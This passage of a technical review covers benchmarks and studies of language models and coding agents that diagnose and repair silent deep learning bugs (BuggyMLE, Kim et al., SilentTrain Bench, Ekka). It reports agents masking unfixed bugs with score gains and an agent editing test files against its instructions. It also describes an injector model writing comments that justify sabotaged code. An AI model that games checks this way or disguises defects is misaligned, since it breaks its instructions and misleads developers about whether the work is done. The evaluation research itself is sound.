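4. Record a variant as an alternative fix if its average is at least as good as that of the known fix.
5. Take the variants that score at least as well as the program they came from, keep the best five, and repeat from step 2 with each of them.

The search ran for up to 48 hours per program. Each round started from the previous round's variants, so an alternative fix could include many changes. The search could also pass through variants that improved on the buggy program but did not yet match the known fix.

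The search found an average of 69 alternatives for each planted fault and 28 for each real program. The three programs that classify digits accounted for 701 of the 899 alternatives for planted faults, probably because the task is easy and many settings work. The search found no alternatives for four of the 22 programs, though a longer search might have found some. Humbatova and colleagues ran the same kind of search on 33 faults and found fewer alternatives, with averages of 53 for planted faults and 20 for real ones. They found none for 11 of the 33.

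Kim and colleagues then rescored every diagnosis against whichever accepted fix it matched best. Recall changed as follows:

| | Planted faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.62 → 0.79 |
| DeepFD | 0.31 → 0.68 | 0.30 → 0.50 |
| Neuralint | 0.31 → 0.50 | 0.08 → 0.22 |
| UMLAUT | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.07 → 0.11 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.23 → 0.27 | 0.04 → 0.09 |

Rescoring against more than one answer key narrowed GPT-4's gap between planted and real faults from 0.38 to 0.21. The increase in recall came from four programs, including D7, where it rose from 0.10 to 0.55, and D8, from 0.20 to 0.70. DeepFD gained even more than GPT-4 on the planted faults, so part of GPT-4's original lead came from using a single answer key. The study's headline claim that GPT-4 localized faults 44% better than the next tool is based on the rescored F₃, 0.79 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for DeepFD.

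The new scores are too high because they count some lucky guesses as correct. D8 has 73 alternative fixes, so a diagnosis has 73 extra chances to match, and a random list would also score higher under this rule. But the original scores leave out good suggestions that nobody had recorded, so GPT-4's useful recall on the real programs probably lies between 0.62 and 0.79.

### What counts as the root cause

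If dozens of different changes restore a program's performance, it is not obvious which mistake caused the problem. Suppose a program combines a high learning rate with an optimizer that needs a low one. Lowering the learning rate may fix the training, and so may switching to an optimizer that tolerates the high rate. The fault is the combination of the two settings, so a developer who blames the optimizer is correct but would be marked wrong if the answer key listed only the learning rate.

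DeepCrime plants a fault by changing one known setting, so restoring the old value removes the mistake. A forum program may never have had a good version, so its answer key is just what one person recommended. Such a key can be weak, as in D8, where the recorded fix raises accuracy from 0.28 to only 0.35 and the alternatives average about 0.19 higher than that. Humbatova and colleagues suggest that some Stack Overflow answers are only partial fixes. GPT-4 therefore scored low on D8 partly because it disagreed with a mediocre answer.

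However, some of the alternatives may fix only the symptom. Some also differ so much from the recorded fix that they are closer to new programs than to repairs. For the forum program D4, the 13 alternatives differ from the recorded fix in an average of 9.5 of the program's 12 settings. Treating all of those differences as faults in the original would be misleading.

Undoing the changes in a fix one at a time could help narrow down the cause by showing which changes are needed. Kim and colleagues call this patch minimization and say that nobody has explored it for deep learning faults. It could take a lot of computation, because each check would need several training runs. Even then, a program might have two minimal fixes, such as changing the learning rate or changing the optimizer in the example above. Anyone scoring answers on the root cause would have to accept both or explain why one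 is better.

### Repairing the programs

The repair test used 30 programs, the same nine with real faults and 21 with planted ones. Eight of the planted faults were in a program that estimates where a person is looking from a picture of an eye. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Each model received the code, the task and the dataset, and had to return values for the program's settings. It could change 12 kinds of setting, such as the learning rate, the loss function and the number of layers.

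The experiment compared the models with four other methods. Random search tries random combinations of settings and keeps the best. HEBO and BOHB are general tuning methods that use earlier results to choose the next combination. These three could take up to 20 times the buggy program's training time for each repair. The fourth, AutoTrainer, is the tool with preset remedies that Cao and colleagues also tested, and it applies to only 21 of the 30 programs.

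Kim and colleagues measured each repair by its improvement rate, which is the same calculation as the "progress" measure in BuggyMLE:

improvement rate = (repaired score − buggy score) / (known fix's score − buggy score)

An improvement rate of 1 means the repair did as well as the known fix. For instance, the forum program D5 had an accuracy of 0.66, which the known fix raised to 0.75. GPT-4's repairs reached 0.68 on average, a rate of 0.22.

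| | Median improvement rate | Programs significantly improved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 28 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.00 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.95 | 28 |
| HEBO | 0.55 | 19 |
| Random search | 0.55 | 17 |
| BOHB | 0.45 | 19 |
| AutoTrainer | 0.18 | 10 |

The study claims an 82% advantage in repair for GPT-4 because its median was 1.00, compared with 0.55 for the best competitors. GPT-4 did this without training any candidates, while the search methods had to train every combination they tried. More time helped the search methods. Random search significantly improved 17 programs when given 20 times the original training time, and 23 when given 50 times. A significant improvement can still be small, as with D5, which is among the 28 programs counted as improved by GPT-4.

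The advantage over random search came mostly from the planted faults. Medians calculated from the average score on each program show the difference:

| | Planted faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random search | 0.47 | 0.89 |

GPT-4 had a better average than random search on four of the nine real programs, tied on two and did worse on three. Two of those three were D7 and D8, the programs it had failed to diagnose. In D7, the known fix reduces the error from 7.20 to 0.13. GPT-4's repairs left it at 4.16 on average, while random search reduced it to 0.91. In D8, random search reached an accuracy of 0.57, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4.

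No method repaired the ninth program, D9. Its accuracy stayed close to the original 0.10, although the known fix achieves 0.99. One of D9's faults is in the data preprocessing, which the methods could not change. GPT-4 had included preprocessing in its diagnosis, but the restriction to 12 kinds of change prevented it from acting on this correct finding.

GPT-4's repairs were also more consistent than those of the search methods. Over ten attempts on each classifier with a planted fault, accuracy after its repairs had a standard deviation of 0.01 or less, while the standard deviation for random search reached 0.41 on one digit classifier. D7 was again an exception, because the error after GPT-4's repairs averaged 4.16 with a standard deviation of 2.96, so the result depended heavily on which answer a developer got. The study reports an average standard deviation of 0.023 for GPT-4, which is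 too low to include D7.

### Why repair did not need a diagnosis

GPT-4 made good repairs, but the test did not require it to work out what was wrong first. The prompt asked for suitable settings for a given program, task and dataset, without revealing which settings the buggy version had used. A model can answer with settings typical of a good Reuters classifier, whatever the fault was.

Kim and colleagues had first tried a prompt that pointed to the buggy code with its faulty settings. The results hardly changed, so they concluded that the model did not seem to use the information. They attribute the language models' success to their ability to predict repetitive patterns, which is well suited to choosing common settings. They expect repairs in ordinary software to be harder because those depend on the program's logic.

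The scores support this explanation. GPT-4's repaired programs have the same average accuracy, 0.81, for all seven planted faults in the Reuters classifier. Its average scores also match within each of the other three programs, across three CIFAR-10 faults, three digit faults and eight eye-gaze faults. GPT-3.5 shows the same pattern, even on the eye-gaze program, where its repairs varied widely from one attempt to the next. The models seem to have recommended settings for four programs rather than repaired 21 separate faults, so the 21 successes are much less independent than they look.

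Kim and colleagues also compared the repairs with the known fixes. Random search, HEBO and BOHB changed about 80% to 90% of a program's settings whenever they improved it significantly. The GPT models changed fewer settings, but still more than the known fixes did. A developer who receives such a repair gets a better program but isn't told which changes mattered.

For each successful repair, Kim and colleagues calculated what share of the kinds of change in the known fix also appeared in the repair. For the GPT models, the average was 0.62 on real programs and 0.18 on planted faults. Each planted fault needs one kind of change, so fewer than one in five successful repairs of planted faults included the change that reversed the mistake. When they also accepted the alternative fixes, the overlap rose to 0.95 for real programs and 0.92 for planted faults. They interpret this as evidence that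 the models found valid alternative solutions, but it is equally compatible with repairs that compensate for a mistake and leave it in the code.

The low overlap is hard to reconcile with the identical scores. If most repairs had left the planted mistakes in place, seven different mistakes should have produced at least slightly different results. The overlap figure may partly depend on how the researchers classified the changes. Either way, successful repair and correct diagnosis were largely separate in this experiment. GPT-4 named every planted fault when asked for a diagnosis, yet the three models' repairs rarely matched the recorded correction.

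Developers usually diagnose a fault before they repair it, and Kim and colleagues had planned to test whether the repair tools would do better when given the localization tools' output. They dropped the plan because the language models repaired the programs almost perfectly without that output. D7 would have been a good test case, since its only fault is the learning rate and GPT-4 could neither find that fault reliably nor fix it.

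## Coding agents on bugs planted in whole machine learning projects

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 diagnosed programs by reading a single file, without running it. A coding agent can train the model, look at the score, edit several files and try again. Wu and colleagues built the BuggyMLE benchmark to test agents this way on whole projects, each with one to 60 planted bugs. The strongest agent often restored a project's score but left some of the bugs in the code. On projects with ten bugs, it recovered 92.2% of the original score on average but fully repaired only 13.6% of the projects.

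### How the bugs get into the projects

The 22 test projects come from public competitions on Kaggle, with tasks such as spotting cacti in aerial photographs, predicting taxi fares and recognizing whale calls. The competitions supplied only data and a grading script, so Wu and colleagues first built a working project of several files for each one. Only half of these clean projects score above the median competitor, so an agent has plenty of room to improve on the original.

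A language model agent called the injector then explores each clean project and plants bugs. It has a budget that sets how many files, separate blocks of code and lines it must change, but no list of bug types to choose from. Automatic checks run the altered project and accept it only if it crashes or its score worsens by more than three standard deviations of the normal variation between runs. If nobody has measured that variation, the score must worsen by at least 10%. When a set of changes fails the checks, the injector gets feedback and tries again, up to five times.

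An agent told to break a program also makes harmless changes, so a separate procedure, called the oracle, identifies which changes matter. It reverts them one by one, starting with those most likely to affect the result, until the clean score returns. Then it applies each change alone to the clean project. A change that lowers the score by itself counts as a bug, and one with no effect is a decoy. In the first version of the benchmark, 97 of the 364 planted changes had no material effect on the test score, so without the oracle more than a quarter of the answer key would have been harmless changes. The oracle can still miss bugs, because two changes that do damage only in combination may each look harmless alone.

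Wu and colleagues made easier versions of each project by removing bugs one at a time and saving the project when ten, five and one remained, so the bug in the easiest version also appears in the other two. For the hardest tier, they doubled the size of each project and planted 23 to 60 bugs in each. Of the 1,068 bugs in this tier, 97.6% did damage on their own. Only this tier includes bugs that crash the program. All the other bugs are silent, meaning they don't cause a crash.

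### What the agent knows and how the grading works

The repair agent receives the buggy project, a description of the competition and the clean project's score. It can run any command and edit any file. It does not see the original code or any description of the bugs.

Telling the agent the clean score makes the task easier, because the agent can compare its own result with that target and decide whether to keep looking. A developer rarely knows how well a program would do without its bugs. One of the ten-bug projects identifies who wrote short passages, and its clean score is a loss of 0.416. An agent that Wu and colleagues had trained for this work fixed seven of the bugs in a single turn and, after repairing a data split that it had broken, reached a loss of 0.429. It treated the small remaining gap as a sign of more bugs and found the last three.

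After the agent stops, an evaluator runs the repaired project in a fresh container and grades it. A project counts as fully repaired if its recovery is at least 0.99, it still uses the affected modules, and every bug site has a genuine fix, which a language model checks.

### Results on 22 projects per tier

Each agent attempted each project once. The table shows the share of projects fully repaired, with the average recovery (capped at 100% per project) in brackets.

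| | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | About 50 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.5% (99.8%) | 31.8% (88.4%) | 13.6% (92.2%) | 9.1% (77.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.9% (95.5%) | 27.3% (85.5%) | 31.8% (86.4%) | 0% (64.3%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.3% (27.3%) | 13.6% (41.2%) | 13.6% (18.5%) | 4.5% (22.4%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 77.3% (89.5%) | 18.2% (75.2%) | 0% (71.1%) | 0% (41.3%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on planted bugs | 72.7% (81.5%) | 22.7% (77.4%) | 18.2% (81.1%) | 0% (14.1%) |
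| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 13.6% (62.1%) | 0% (49.3%) | 0% (48.8%) | 0% (4.1%) |

Haiku 5.5 is Anthropic's cheapest current model. Qwen3.5-9B is a small open model, and the trained version is the agent from the authorship example.

Each tier has only 22 projects, so one project changes a score by 4.5 percentage points. Opus's 13.6% is three projects (95% confidence interval about 3% to 35%), and Sonnet's 31.8% is seven (about 14% to 55%). These results do not establish which of the two is better at ten bugs, and the trained model's one-project lead over Opus is even weaker evidence of a difference.

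Gemini fully repaired six of the 22 one-bug projects (27.3%). Its average recovery was also 27.3%, so the other 16 must have scored close to zero. The code in those 16 projects ran before Gemini started work on it. The scoring procedure stops early if the code no longer compiles, if the agent has changed nothing or if the program bypasses the buggy modules. Gemini's low scores may therefore reflect broken or abandoned attempts more than wrong diagnoses.

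### Why a normal score did not mean a full repair

Average recovery exaggerates the gap between the two measures. The untrained Qwen model fixed none of the ten bugs in the authorship project, yet its recovery there was 0.60. Counting the projects that regained at least 99% of the clean score gives a fairer comparison. Opus reached that level on 14 of the 22 ten-bug projects (64%), but only three of these met all the conditions for full repair, and the repairs in the other 11 failed inspection.

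Opus may have failed because it never noticed some of the bugs. It may also have made changes that improved the score without fixing the bugs. Or it may have fixed nearly all of them and still failed, because passing the test requires fixing every bug.

#### The effect of requiring every bug

Opus fixed the bug in 95.5% of the one-bug projects. If it fixed each bug in a ten-bug project independently and with the same probability, it would fix all ten in about 63% (0.955¹⁰) of projects, or about 14 of 22. It did so in three, so the requirement to fix all ten bugs does not by itself explain the result.

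But Opus did not keep up its one-bug rate. On the ten-bug projects, it fixed 80.9% of the individual bugs, and 0.809¹⁰ is about 12%, very close to the observed 13.6%. The same calculation for the other agents gives:

| | Bugs fixed, 1-bug projects | Bugs fixed, 10-bug projects | Full repair expected at 10 bugs | Full repair observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.5% | 80.9% | 12% | 13.6% |
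| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.9% | 84.1% | 18% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 77.3% | 73.2% | 4% | 0% |
| Trained Qwen3.5-9B | 81.8% | 80.9% | 12% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.3% | 22.3% | under 0.1% | 13.6% |

The effect of the strict requirement is clearest in Haiku's results. Its rate of fixing individual bugs fell only slightly, from 77.3% in projects with one bug to 75.5% with five and 73.2% with ten, but the number of projects it fully repaired fell from 17 to four and then to none. The full-repair scores alone therefore understate Haiku's ability to debug projects with ten bugs.

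Gemini's results differ most from the calculation because its successes were clustered. It fixed 49 of the 220 bugs, and 30 of those were in the three projects it repaired completely. Repairs are not independent, because an agent that understands a project well, or just keeps it running, will probably fix many of its bugs.

Wu and colleagues attribute the decline across tiers to code complexity. Their Code Complexity Index combines ten measures of a project's size, its internal dependencies and the size of the patch it needs. Across eight public coding benchmarks, the index accounts for 95.1% of the variation in average success rates, and patch size is its strongest component. They acknowledge that eight benchmarks are few and that the index does not measure what the code means. The figures for Haiku suggest a simpler explanation for much of the decline on BuggyMLE, which is that an agent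 has more chances to fail when it has ten bugs to fix.

#### Bugs that the agent never touched

Opus's fall from 95.5% to 80.9% still needs explaining. Some of it may be chance, since if Opus's true rate were 81% throughout, it would fix at least 21 of 22 single bugs about 6% of the time. But there are also reasons to expect a real fall.

Wu and colleagues checked whether each agent had edited the places where the bugs were. Across the three easier tiers combined, Opus, Sonnet 5.5 and the trained Qwen model edited nearly all of them. The untrained Qwen model edited about a third, so most of its failures are bugs it never touched. On the ten-bug projects, Opus left 42 of the 220 bugs unfixed, about two for each project it failed to repair, but it had probably edited the code at most of those sites.

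An edit does not prove that the agent recognized the bug. If Opus replaced a whole function with a better model, it would change the lines around a bug whether or not it had noticed the bug. An agent may also notice a suspicious line but leave it unchanged because it decides the line is deliberate. The count of edited sites can rule out that Opus worked in the wrong part of the project, but it can't show how many of the bugs Opus could have explained.

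#### Better scores with the bugs still there

Wu and colleagues conclude that strong models make up for unfixed bugs by improving the model elsewhere, and the competition rankings support this. On the ten-bug tier, Opus's version ranked above the clean original in ten of the 22 projects. Opus fully repaired only three projects, so at least seven of those ten still weren't fully repaired. On the one-bug tier, Opus also outranked the original in 14 projects that it had repaired, where it had no unfixed bugs to make up for.

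GPT-4 did much the same when it chose settings for small programs with planted bugs. A better score may be enough for someone who only wants to place high in a competition, but a team that later reuses the data code with a different model will still have the bug.

This strategy is less likely to hide a failure in a one-bug project. The target score is hard to reach without fixing the bug, so reaching it is good evidence of a fix. With ten bugs, an agent can reach the target by fixing the worst ones and adding an improvement or two, then stop while other bugs remain. Knowing the clean score helped the trained agent find its last three bugs in the authorship project, but it can also lead an agent to stop too early.

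A repair can also meet the 99% threshold with small bugs still in the code. The clean cactus classifier scores 0.99992, so any repaired version above about 0.990 passes the score check, even if a remaining bug lowers its score by half a percentage point. In the three easier tiers, many of the bugs individually change the test score by less than 0.1.

The share of bugs an agent fixes does not determine how much of the score it recovers. On the ten-bug tier, Opus and the trained Qwen model both fixed 80.9% of the bugs, but Opus recovered 92.2% of the score and Qwen 81.1%. On the hardest tier, Sonnet 5.5 fixed 86.3% of the bugs and Opus only 54.9%, yet Opus recovered more of the score and made two full repairs, while Sonnet made none.

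Wu and colleagues found the same kind of gap in a larger experiment, which ran six models on 200 other projects, including ten built by people for medical data. On the 190 projects from Kaggle datasets, each with ten altered blocks of code, Claude Opus 5 regained the clean score in 69% of runs and fixed the verified bugs in 53%. This 16-point gap is much smaller than the 50-point gap for Opus 5.5 on the ten-bug tier, but the two are hard to compare because the larger experiment used a different model, counted altered blocks rather than bugs, and relied on one review of the whole patch rather than a separate check of each bug.

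### Bugs that leave the validation score alone

Some bugs damage only the predictions on the test data, as the off-by-one error in label numbering did, so the agent can't detect them from any score it sees. Wu and colleagues examined the repairs of ten models bug by bug, and all ten fixed these hidden bugs less often than bugs that lowered the validation score. One project that detects insults in online comments had a single bug, a line that added random noise to the predictions just before saving them. The validation score was 0.804, close to the expected 0.809. The untrained Qwen model mistook that small difference for the problem and spent 43 turns on the project, partly on changing how the code converted text into numbers. It never opened the file that added the noise, and its recovery was 0.72. The trained version read the code that writes the predictions and had removed the line by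 its sixth turn.

Most models did worst on bugs in the last step of a project, which formats and saves the predictions. Over the three easier tiers, the untrained Qwen model fixed 4% of these bugs, Claude Sonnet 5 fixed 19%, Sonnet 5.5 fixed 69%, Opus 5.5 fixed 76% and the trained Qwen model fixed 83%. Running the program and watching the score after each fix doesn't help agents with this kind of mistake. They have to read the code and know what it should do, much as ChatGPT did with the programs from Stack Overflow.

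### How natural the planted bugs look

Claude Opus 5 rated every bug from 1 to 5 for how plausibly a competent engineer could introduce it by accident. Of the 222 different bugs in the three easier tiers, nearly half got a 4 or 5, and about 7% got a 1, meaning obvious sabotage.

One of the highly rated bugs is in a project that recognizes dog breeds. The code switches the network into training mode once, before the first pass through the data, rather than at the start of every pass. The first validation run switches it to evaluation mode, and it stays there, so part of the network stops adapting to the data for 44 of the 45 passes. Bugs in the middle of the scale use real techniques in the wrong place. One example rounds probabilities to 0 or 1 even though the competition score depends on their order. The bugs rated 1 tend to depend on an invented fact about the dataset or the library.

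To check these ratings, Wu and colleagues asked a machine learning practitioner to judge 30 randomly chosen bugs without seeing the model's scores. The practitioner considered 27 of them plausible in a real project, and also agreed with the model's broad rating on 27. The 95% confidence interval for the plausible share is about 73% to 98%. The check also relied on one person's opinion of individual bugs, and did not assess whether a real project would contain ten or fifty of them at once.

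All ten models that Wu and colleagues examined fixed the most realistic bugs least often. They confirmed this for Claude Sonnet 5, without relying on a model's judgment, by checking which planted lines remained in its final code. Sonnet 5 had completely removed 16% of the bugs rated 4 or 5 for realism and 27% to 28% of those rated lower. The difference also appeared within projects that contained both higher-rated and lower-rated bugs, so it is not only because harder projects have bugs that are more realistic.

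The average score on BuggyMLE is therefore higher than it would be if all the planted bugs looked natural. Agents may score lower on the realistic bugs partly because many of them are poor choices rather than clear errors, such as discarding too many negative examples. Nothing in the code contradicts such a choice, so the agent has to judge whether it suits the data. The realism rating may also partly measure how hard a bug is to spot, since a change that blends into the surrounding code looks both natural and harmless.

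The injector also wrote comments beside many of its changes to justify them. In the projects that work with text, 46.9% of the changes came with a plausible justification. Such a comment might persuade an agent that the code is deliberate, but an unusually defensive one could draw attention to the changed line. Running the same projects with the comments removed would show which effect is stronger.

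### The model that checks the repairs

Claude Haiku 5.5 judged whether each bug in the benchmark was fixed. It had a record of what the injector changed and how the change did damage, so its task was easier than finding the bug. But the full-repair scores depend heavily on its accuracy. If it wrongly rejected 5% of good fixes, independently of one another, a perfect agent would pass only 60% of the ten-bug projects. If it was too lenient, the true number of full repairs would be lower than reported.

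The practitioner's blind ratings covered only the realism of the bugs, so they can't show whether Haiku judged the repairs correctly. The projects with one bug provide some reassurance, because the same ones passed on score and on inspection. Wu and colleagues expected this match, since only removing the bug should restore the score. If Haiku often rejected good fixes, some of these projects would have passed on score but failed inspection. In projects with several bugs, the score can't serve as a check, and each repair may be harder to judge when an agent has rewritten the code around it.

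In the experiment on 200 projects, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the reviewing, and Wu and colleagues compared three levels of strictness. Requiring the patch to fix the verified bugs lowered the scores noticeably. Also requiring that it not bypass the faulty code or add a new defect lowered them by only a few more points and did not change the ranking of the models. The main result therefore does not seem to depend on the finer details of what counts as a proper repair.

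### Conditions that helped or held back the agents

Agents could take up to 80 turns on the ten-bug and 50-bug projects, and some had lower limits on easier projects. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never reached their limits and stopped on their own with bugs still in the code. The limit mattered more for the small models. On the hardest tier, every run by the trained Qwen model ended when it reached its turn limit or its limit on text length, often before it had produced a valid set of predictions.

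Wu and colleagues ran the Claude models without extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it acts. They also capped the recent Claude models' output at 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) per turn. Gemini 3.8 Flash kept its default thinking and could write ten times as much per turn. Opus and Sonnet may therefore have scored lower than they could have, and a comparison with Gemini is not on equal terms.

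The trained Qwen model had a different kind of advantage because it learned from successful repairs by five larger models and then practised on 40 projects with planted bugs. On the harder projects, half of its reward depended on the share of bugs that a judge considered fixed and half on the recovered score, so it was practising almost exactly what full repair measures. Nobody is known to have trained Opus that way. The training projects shared no code or data with the test projects, but the method of planting bugs was the same, so the model may have learned what such bugs tend to look like.

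The training also helped the model with more general software work. Its success rate on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from software projects, rose from 24.3% to 33.0%. It had mixed results at building machine learning projects from scratch, which Wu and colleagues list among the limitations of their method. They did not test the trained model on deep learning bugs that developers had made.

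### Other tests in which agents run the code

Two other tests give agents a deep learning project to debug, and both are much smaller. *ML-Dev-Bench* (Padigela, Shah and Juyal, 2025) includes seven debugging tasks among its 30 development tasks. The best two agents, both based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved the same four. Two were crashes from arrays with mismatched shapes, and the others were a loss that turned into "not a number" and the wrong normalization for a pretrained model. Both agents failed on the task that combined problems in the model and the data loader. These models are old now, and seven tasks are too few to measure anything precisely. Test designers can still learn from the agent based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which often modified the test files although its instructions forbade this.

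*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes SilentTrain Bench, a set of ten projects that each contain one silent training bug. An agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 created the tasks using Jiang and colleagues' published collection of silent errors and the histories of real fixes in libraries such as PyTorch. A solver has to patch the code, and its score from 0 to 100 depends on whether the patch restores the program's performance.

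The first five versions were too easy, with Muse Spark scoring above 92 on the tasks that it had made itself. The review of one early version, also by a language model, pointed to tasks such as a missing `zero_grad()` call, a well-known mistake that the solvers had probably memorized. Li and colleagues then continued in two ways. In one, the agent went on revising the tasks alone. In the other, people told it to use jobs that take hours, to build each project from complete files instead of shortened stand-ins, and to grade the program's behaviour against that of the buggy version. The scores on the best version from each were:

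| | Agent alone | With human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 | 64.2 |
| Muse Glimmer | 85.6 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 83.8 | 48.8 |

All three models scored at least 23 points lower on the guided version. The source of the bugs was the same in both, so the difference came from the surrounding project, the length of the job and the grading. Li and colleagues gave all three instructions together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. They also picked the version with the lowest Muse Spark score among those that passed review, which makes the tasks look somewhat harder than a fresh run would. They did not use Nemotron in the selection, though, and its score fell the most. The figures are rough because there were only ten tasks, with one attempt at each.

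So a bug planted in a short excerpt can be much easier than a similar bug in a complete project. The guided scores are not directly comparable with BuggyMLE's full-repair rates, which look low beside them, because each guided task has only one bug and the score is an average that can include partial credit. The nearest comparison is BuggyMLE's one-bug tier, where Opus 5.5 fully repaired 21 of 22 projects.

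The gap between partial and complete success also appears outside debugging. In *MLOps-Bench*, Tran, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to change real machine learning projects, for example by adding a check on incoming data. The best agent completed 31.2% of the tasks but passed 68.7% of the individual tests. Over half of those tests, 736 of 1,299, only check that existing behaviour still works, and an agent that did nothing would presumably pass them. The test pass rate therefore starts well above zero, as score recovery does in BuggyMLE.

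Neither Wu and colleagues nor Padigela and colleagues report how engineers would do on the same bugs, and no human score turned up for SilentTrain Bench. The competition rankings in BuggyMLE do not provide this comparison because the competitors were building their own models rather than repairing someone else's. An engineer with the same information might also restore the score, stop there and leave two bugs in the code.

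## Diagnosing silent failures taken from working AI systems

Working AI systems have no record of their bugs like the one in BuggyMLE, so researchers check a model's answer against the cause that engineers eventually found. Three groups have tested models or agents on such failures. Researchers at the University of Washington and Amazon used errors in software that runs trained language models. Another Amazon team had an agent trace problems in large training jobs, and OpenAI used problems from its own research. OpenAI's models explained fewer than one in ten of the company's hardest problems, while the training-job agent traced every problem its team counted. Much of that difference comes from how each group chose failures and judged answers.

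### Errors in the software that runs language models

*EKKA* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) studies inference, the stage at which a finished model answers requests. Companies often run large models in a serving framework, a program that uses many optimizations to answer requests quickly. A mistake in one of these optimizations can make the answers worse without causing an error, and is as hard to trace as a silent bug in training code.

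Google's Gemma 3 model failed silently in vLLM, a popular serving framework. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, dropped by nearly 30%. When asked for the price of a sandwich order, it answered $100, while the same model in a reference program answered $29. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before finding the cause. Some layers of Gemma 3 use a sliding window, which limits them to nearby text, but vLLM applied the window to every layer.

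To find more cases, Gu and colleagues searched the public bug reports of vLLM and SGLang, another serving framework, for words such as "accuracy" and "garbage". They read the results by hand and kept 90 silent errors, 70 of which developers had closed. About 31% of the closed errors came from the framework's own logic, 26% from the code that defines a model, and 24% from kernels, the low-level routines that run on graphics processors. The remaining 19% came from rounding, with no logical mistake in the code.

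For their benchmark, they considered only errors in model code and kernels, which left 36 of the 70. They could use 12 of these. Of the rest, nine involved models too large for their hardware, seven needed particular GPUs, and eight depended on unsupported features, old versions or unusual conditions. They added five newer errors, for a total of 17, and packaged each with a script that reproduces it. The benchmark underrepresents the largest models and newest hardware, and it leaves out errors in the framework's own logic, the most common source.

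### Comparing a faulty program with a correct one

Developers had compared the framework with another program in about half of the closed cases. Ekka automates this comparison. Its usual reference is Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library whose versions of the models are slower but trusted. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the same prompts through both programs and record the output of every component, along with the order in which the components ran.
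2. Match the components. A language model does this by reading the code, because the two programs divide up the work differently. For example, vLLM combines three attention calculations that the reference performs separately.
3. Convert the outputs to the same shape. The language model writes a short program for each pair of components, and an automatic check returns any program whose results have the wrong format.
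4. Measure how far apart the outputs are, and find the first component after which they stay apart.

Two correct programs never agree exactly, because both round their numbers to save memory. Ekka therefore compares the difference with the amount of rounding error in the reference:

error ratio = ‖T − F‖ / ‖R − F‖

Here T is the output of a component in the suspect program, R is the reference's output with the same rounding, and F is the reference's output at full precision. The bars mean the size of the difference. The actual formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. If rounding puts the reference 0.02 away from the full-precision answer and the suspect program is also 0.02 away, the ratio is 1. If the suspect program is 0.34 away, the ratio is 17, which was the value at the faulty attention step in the Gemma 3 case.

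Ekka treats any ratio above 1.5 as suspicious. In tests on correct programs, 99% of components stayed below 1.41 even for the worst pairing of model and framework. The faulty components in nine of the benchmark errors had ratios from 3.13 to 1,094. The ratio therefore separates faulty components from correct ones well, as long as the outputs are matched up properly. Because an error carries over into later components, a language model reads the whole sequence of ratios to find where they rise and stay high. It then lists the three components it considers most likely to be faulty, in order of confidence.

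A diagnosis counts as correct if the faulty component is among those three, even if it doesn't identify the line of code or explain the mistake. In the Gemma 3 case, naming the attention operation was enough, without mentioning the sliding window, so a developer would still have had to work out what was wrong with the operation. The benchmark does not test repairs.

### Ekka against plain coding agents

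Gu and colleagues compared Ekka with two general coding agents, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenCode. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had to name three components. The general agents received the original bug report, the code, the model and the script that reproduced the error.

On all 17 errors, Ekka was right in 80% of single attempts. Given five attempts, it found 15 of the errors (88%) at least once. Gu and colleagues describe these results as 24% to 34% better than the plain agents' results, but don't say whether they mean percentage points. The five-attempt figures fit whole numbers of errors only if they do, which would mean that Mini-SWE-Agent found 11 errors and OpenCode found ten. On single attempts, the two agents would then have scored about 52% and 46%.

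They published exact scores for the first nine errors, including a second set of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model:

| | Sonnet 4.5, one attempt | Sonnet 4.5, five attempts | Haiku 4.5, one attempt | Haiku 4.5, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekka | 84% | 88% | 67% | 77% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 60% | 66% | 31% | 66% |
| OpenCode | 48% | 66% | 27% | 55% |

Even with the smaller model, Ekka did better on a single attempt than either plain agent did with the larger one. Ekka with Haiku diagnosed the Gemma 3 error correctly in all five attempts, Mini-SWE-Agent in one and OpenCode in none. The plain agents often followed irrelevant code or superficial differences, much as ChatGPT had with the Stack Overflow programs.

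Naming three components makes it easier to be right by luck. The attention operation was the faulty component in three of the nine errors, so a list that always named attention and any two of the other faulty components would be right for five of the nine, or 56%. That score matches or beats most of the plain agents' single-attempt scores but is well below Ekka's 84%, although nobody could choose the list without knowing the answers.

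The comparison measures the value of the procedure more than the skill of the language model. Gu and colleagues do not list the reference program among the materials they gave the plain agents, so part of Ekka's advantage may come from having one. The rest of the advantage depends on the tools that help Ekka compare outputs. When Gu and colleagues removed the helper tools and worked examples for converting outputs, but still supplied the correct matching of components, Ekka's single-attempt score on the nine errors fell from 84% to 39%, below either plain agent's score with the same model. A bad comparison can mislead the model by making working components look faulty.

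The benchmark's creators also built Ekka, so they may have tuned it to the errors they had. They started with the nine errors above and added eight later. Ekka's overall score implies that it was right in about 75% of attempts on the added errors, so there is little sign that it was tuned to the first nine.

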